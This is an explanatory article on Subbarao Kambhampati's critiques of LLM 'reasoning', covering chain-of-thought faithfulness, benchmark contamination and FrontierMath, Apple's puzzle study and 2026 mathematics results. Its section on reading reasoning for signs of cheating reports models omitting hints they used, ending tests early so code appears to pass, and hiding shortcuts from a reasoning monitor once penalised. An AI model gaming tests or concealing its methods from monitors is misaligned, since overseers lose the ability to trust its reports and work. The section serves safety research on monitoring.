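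This is good evidence against presenting the working text as a reason to trust the answer. It is weaker evidence against calling it "thinking", because the study varied what people saw, not what the text was called. Fluent working text might be just as persuasive if it were labelled "intermediate tokens".

He also worries that the word misdirects research. Researchers who regard the text as thinking may assume that making it readable improves the model. DeepSeek pushed R1 toward readable English after an earlier version had mixed English with Chinese, and Kambhampati and his coauthors say this made it somewhat less accurate. In another of the group's studies, R1's rambling text was the most useful for training smaller models, yet people rated it the hardest to interpret. The group would rather let models use whatever works, including strings of numbers that correspond to no word. Kambhampati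 devoted a harangue to that idea on November 3, 2025.

Some researchers who spoke to Quanta for its July 2026 article share part of this worry. Pradeep Dasigi of the Allen Institute for AI said that taking the text too seriously may leave better methods unexplored. Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic doubted that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to describe their reasoning faithfully. The article also reports a study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answer.

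Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed. He said that the model that had solved a famous problem in geometry "is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could look at the chain of thought. Quanta notes that OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another model. The proof is correct either way, but readers can't be sure from a summary edited by people how the model found it.

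### McDermott's warning and Bach's reply

The position paper connects this dispute to an old complaint about AI. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", which Quanta quotes at length. Programmers at the time liked to give parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which McDermott called wishful mnemonics. A program runs the same way whatever its parts are called, so the name is no evidence that anything in it understands, and it is most likely to fool the programmer. He suggested calling the main loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

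"Intermediate tokens" is Kambhampati's G0034. (By the same standard, "mumbling" is a wishful mnemonic too, since mumbling is something people do.)

On September 1, 2026, he cited McDermott in an exchange with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach to warn against attributing mental states to machines. Bach replied that LLMs work because they reproduce human mental patterns.

Bach identifies a real difference from 1976. McDermott's programmers created the resemblance to a mind by choosing the names, whereas an LLM acquires it from human writing. But learning from human writing would make a model's text sound thoughtful whether or not the process behind it resembled thought. Kambhampati and his coauthors make this point when they suggest that the models imitate routines found in their training data. McDermott's test leaves open whether G0034 really understands something, but requires evidence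 that would still be convincing without the name. It doesn't decide between Bach and Kambhampati, because Bach's claim and the claim that the resemblance is only on the surface both need such evidence.

### Reading the text for signs of cheating

The most practical objection comes from people who monitor models for safety. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) says written reasoning is very useful to safety researchers but warns that it is not always faithful. Anthropic's researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

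Models do better on some other tests. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models produced plausible arguments for "yes" both times. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% for one production model but was 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The researchers conclude that the working text is useful for assessing outputs but is not a complete account of how the model reached them.

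Kambhampati and colleagues think it unwise to rely on intermediate tokens for safety monitoring. They call it ironic that researchers now plead with AI companies to protect a "fragile" connection between the tokens and the answers. Christian Henning largely agrees in *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, a commentary on their paper. He notes that people are also unreliable when they describe their own thinking and often invent plausible reasons after the fact. He also criticizes a study by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, for treating written reasoning as primary evidence of scheming.

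But a monitor can be useful without a faithful account of the whole process, as long as the text reveals bad behavior often enough. Naru News describes 2025 OpenAI research in which a monitor checked whether a model was ending tests early to make its code appear to pass. The monitor caught 60% of cases when it saw only the model's actions and 95% when it also read the reasoning.

This result is also a problem for the external verification that Kambhampati and his coauthors recommend instead. A model that cheats on a test passes verification without doing the task. A perfect verifier would catch the cheating, but few real tasks have one, and the model's written reasoning can show where the verifier is weak.

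Google's experience supports both sides. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the company's safety report. Over the run, mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

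The rise fits Kambhampati's view that the text shows whatever training has favored, and that text showing no problems proves little. It is harder for him to explain why the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts before the penalty took effect, which is far too many if the text had only an accidental connection with what the model was doing. The run was small and not part of any commercial model, but Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

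## How does he contest benchmark and AGI claims, and has it changed the debate?

AI companies usually announce a new model with a table of test scores. Some people read rising scores as progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most mental work. Kambhampati usually responds by asking how much of the test the model might already have seen.

His September 2023 post about chess was an early case. GPT-3.5's chess had impressed users, so his students gave the model planning problems, which it failed. A system that continues text can learn a lot about likely next moves from the many chess games recorded on the web. The students' test showed that the model's skill at chess was no guide to its skill at planning, though it didn't show that the chess was fake. This matters to anyone who took the chess as a sign of general ability.

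He made a similar point about exams in his interview with Analytics India Magazine. Much of the digital text in Indian languages comes from exam papers, he said, so developers can train an LLM that passes the JEE, India's engineering entrance exam, but still can't write coherently in those languages.

### Who had seen the FrontierMath questions?

On January 19, 2025, Kambhampati posted a harangue "on the seedy optics" of "Building an AGI Moat by Corralling Benchmark Creators". "Moat" is business slang for a lasting advantage over competitors. He was criticizing OpenAI's relationship with Epoch AI, a research group that had introduced a test called FrontierMath two months earlier.

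More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI kept them unpublished so that companies couldn't train on them. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding the same day, in a footnote to the fifth version of its paper. Many of the mathematicians still didn't know about the funding. A contractor for Epoch AI complained about this in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and added that they knew of no agreement to stop OpenAI from training on the problems.

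Epoch AI admitted most of the facts. According to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to all the solutions except those to a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. But Epoch AI had been free to tell its contributors that an AI company was paying, and it conceded that it should have done so more systematically. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

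The holdout set was the best safeguard, since a model can't have learned solutions that its developer never had. But Epoch AI was still "finalizing" the set when it published the clarification, a month after o3's score made headlines. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

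*‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that OpenAI had not yet answered a question about whether it used its access when training o3. The quoted words in the headline came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, who thought the presentation was designed to make OpenAI look closer to AGI than it was.

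Kambhampati's headline made a milder charge, since "optics" implies a conflict of interest rather than cheating, and the evidence supports that charge. Nobody in the dispute produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but outsiders had only an unwritten promise to rely on. Later test results didn't settle the matter. Glazer wrote that o3-mini, a smaller model, scored 11% in Epoch AI's own test, and that nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce the higher scores the company had reported for it. He suggested that extra computation or tools might explain the gap.

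FrontierMath also contained errors, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed them in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's page on the test now discloses both the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access to some of the questions.

### Agents and regulators

Kambhampati joked about the "HUGE YEAR FOR AI AGENTS" eleven days before the FrontierMath harangue. Agents were widely discussed that month. Meyer describes an Axios report that an unnamed company was preparing "Ph.D.-level super-agents", and a complaint by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "twitter hype is out of control again".

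When Kambhampati recommended Russell and Norvig's textbook, he reminded readers that AI researchers had studied agents for decades before companies began selling them. This was a fair reply to people who thought the idea was new, but it didn't address the forecast that agents built on LLMs would soon become useful. His group's research did address part of that forecast. On May 13, 2025, he announced that a journal had accepted a paper by two group members, Siddhant Bhambri and Mudit Verma, which he called a "refutation of the reasoning claims" of ReAct. ReAct is a popular way of building agents in which an LLM alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking actions.

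He is also skeptical of plans for a world AI regulator. In the Analytics India Magazine interview, he said that AI is becoming like electricity, an analogy he claimed to hate, and that the world has no global electrical policy. He thought having one organization write all the rules would be ineffective. He said countries should be free to experiment with their own uses of AI, although he accepted advisory bodies that mix technical and policy experts.

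The analogy works for ordinary uses of AI, such as a hospital's scheduling software, which a national regulator can oversee. It works less well for a model that can break into computers, because the victims may be in any country. Kambhampati gave the interview after the Q* leak in late 2023, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models and that danger was easier to dismiss.

### Distance from the training data

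When the Sunday Harangues resumed on July 13, 2025, Kambhampati wrote that computational complexity "is the wrong measure for LRMs (as it was for LLMs)" and told readers to "think distributional distance instead". Computational complexity is how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Distributional distance is how far a problem lies from the model's training examples.

Two puzzles show the difference. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $n$ discs, the player moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the $n-1$ back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

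$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but not a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. In the river crossing, three clients and their three agents must cross in a boat that holds two, and no client may be with another client's agent unless their own agent is also present. The model may have failed because this puzzle is less similar to its training data. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise with many solutions online, while this version of the river crossing is much rarer.

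The comparison is imperfect, however, because a short solution can be hard to find. The Tower of Hanoi has a fixed rule that gives every move, while the river crossing requires some trial and error, so the crossing might be harder even for a solver that had never seen either puzzle.

The Blocks World results are better evidence. R1 solved fewer than half as many problems once the words were disguised. A search program would do exactly the same work on both versions, so unfamiliar wording, not complexity, can explain the drop.

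His proposal is hard to apply because it requires measuring distance before seeing the result. A researcher can calculate complexity from the problem alone, but calculating distance would require knowing what was in the training data, which the leading companies don't publish, and having a way to decide which differences count. Without such a measurement, anyone can explain a failure by calling the problem distant and a success by calling it close. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small loss in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues also showed that the effect of wording has shrunk.

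### Apple's puzzles and Marcus's verb

The two puzzles became famous in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, the river crossing, a checkers puzzle and Blocks World, and gradually made each one larger. Past a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell to zero. As the problems approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

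Josh Wolfe, a venture capitalist, joked that Apple had "GaryMarcus'd" LLMs. Marcus replied in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Apple's paper had also "Kambhampati'd" them. He took credit for arguing since 1998 that neural networks fail outside their training data, and credited Kambhampati with showing that the text reasoning models produce while working through a problem is less than it seems. He also wrote that Kambhampati was "perhaps the first" to show that o1 had the kind of problem Apple described. That is fair, since Kambhampati's Arizona group had reported in September 2024 that o1-preview did much worse on longer Blocks World problems.

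Kambhampati was less excited. In a message that Marcus quotes, he said that the models' failure to learn any single algorithm reliably "is not a complete deal killer on their use". He thinks of LRMs as learning to approximate the steps of an algorithm over longer and longer stretches. Marcus concluded from the same results that anyone who sees LLMs as a direct route to a transformative AGI is "kidding themselves".

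Critics found simpler explanations for some of the failures. Some of the larger river crossing puzzles had no solution. One critic, writing on LessWrong, reran the Tower of Hanoi test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With nine or more discs, the model often wrote that the full solution was too long to work out by hand, gave the correct procedure, and then listed wrong moves without working through them. The critic thought the shorter working text showed good judgment, because the model had recognized that the task was impractical, and pointed out that the same models could easily write a program to solve the puzzle.

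*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also argues that the test design was at fault, because the Tower of Hanoi answers exceeded the models' output limits at the sizes where they failed. This is convincing for 15 discs, which take 32,767 moves, but less so for eight, which take only 255 moves, or a few thousand tokens. Marcus reports that Claude got just under 80% right with seven discs and almost none with eight. Occasional slips wouldn't produce such a fall, because at a constant error rate per move, doubling the number of moves should have cut Claude's accuracy from 79% to about 62%.

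Apple's researchers found that models are weak at carrying out long procedures by hand, but their results are little evidence about whether a model can reason. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves, and would write a program if they knew how. Marcus answers that AGI should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable standard for a product, but much higher than the word "reasoning" normally implies.

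The result changes when the model can run the program it writes, because the computer then makes the moves. Kambhampati can accept this, since LLM-Modulo also leaves the exact work to conventional software.

### The mathematics of 2026

Contamination is a good objection to a high score on a test with known answers, but not to a model solving a problem that nobody had solved. First Proof, in February 2026, fell between these cases. Entrants had a week to answer ten research-level questions that mathematicians chose because they were unlikely to be in any model's training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the models solved over half, with varying amounts of human help.

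On May 20, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$, and more slowly than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than this limit allows. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, then showed that $\varepsilon$ could be at least 0.014. The extra factor of $n^{0.014}$ is only about 1.2 for a million points, but it grows without limit as points are added.

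MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* suggests that the result was close to the training data, a reading Kambhampati might like. The model used approaches that mathematicians already knew, and its advantage was that it assumed Erdős was wrong and kept trying. Quanta Magazine calls the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Both descriptions can be true. But if a new combination of known ideas counts as close to the training data, so does most of what human mathematicians publish, and closeness is no longer a limitation worth warning about.

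The Erdős result looks something like LLM-Modulo, in which the model guesses and mathematicians serve as the external verifiers. It is also consistent with what Kambhampati said in 2023, that LLMs are excellent at generating ideas.

But a checker can only select from what the guesser offers. If each guess has a probability $q$ of being right, and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ guesses is right is

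$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If each guess has a 10% chance of being right, 15 guesses and a perfect checker raise the chance of success to 79%. If each guess has a one-in-a-million chance, the same setup succeeds only 0.0015% of the time. The first case resembles GPT-4 on short Blocks World problems, where much of the credit belongs to the checker. A random or merely fluent guess has almost no chance of solving a decades-old research problem, so when a model solves one, most of the credit has to go to whatever made its guesses so good.

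This is hard to reconcile with approximate retrieval. In the Analytics India Magazine interview, Kambhampati dismissed the rumored abilities of Q*, saying it "has stored an entire world in itself" and just retrieves information. But there was no existing disproof of Erdős's conjecture to retrieve. His March 2025 argument about verifiers may explain how the models became so capable, but it doesn't make the ability less real. The narrower view he adopted after o1, that LRMs are approximate reasoners with no guarantee of being right, fits the 2026 results much better.

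The same interview contains the line "LLMs can only guess, they cannot verify". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) that a general model, not one fine-tuned for mathematics, produced the Erdős solution without human input. It is hard to see how a model could complete such a long argument without catching any of its own mistakes. Still, mathematicians had to check the proof before they could rely on it, as they do with human proofs.

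### Did anyone change course?

The best evidence of Kambhampati's influence comes from his work as a peer reviewer. *Nature* published DeepSeek's account of R1 on September 17, 2025, and Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* identifies him as one of the reviewers. He praised the company, saying it "basically showed its hand". Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek "reduced anthropomorphizing in its descriptions" in response to the reviewers' comments. Kambhampati had been complaining about this for months, so he probably asked for the change, although the article doesn't identify the reviewer who did. If so, his referee's report, rather than his posts on X, changed how a leading AI company described its best-known model.

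His group has also influenced how other researchers test models. The Google DeepMind researchers who studied self-critique used the Arizona group's Blocks World problems, accepting them as a fair measure even though the results went against his view. Here too, the influence came through published tests and code. His posts may have helped people find them, but that is harder to show.

The term "large reasoning model" is a less certain case. Valmeekam and colleagues used it in September 2024, within weeks of o1's release, and both Apple's researchers and their critics used it the following summer. They may have picked it up from the Arizona group, or the name may have been an obvious choice.

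His effect on the FrontierMath dispute is doubtful. Epoch AI apologized and changed its disclosure policy, but it was responding to the contractor's post and to its own mathematicians. Fortune's article appeared two days after his harangue and quoted Marcus instead. Marcus's new verb and LeCun's endorsement show that prominent critics of LLMs read Kambhampati and agree with him. But both men already doubted LLMs for their own reasons, so their praise is evidence of his standing among skeptics, not evidence that he changed anyone's mind.
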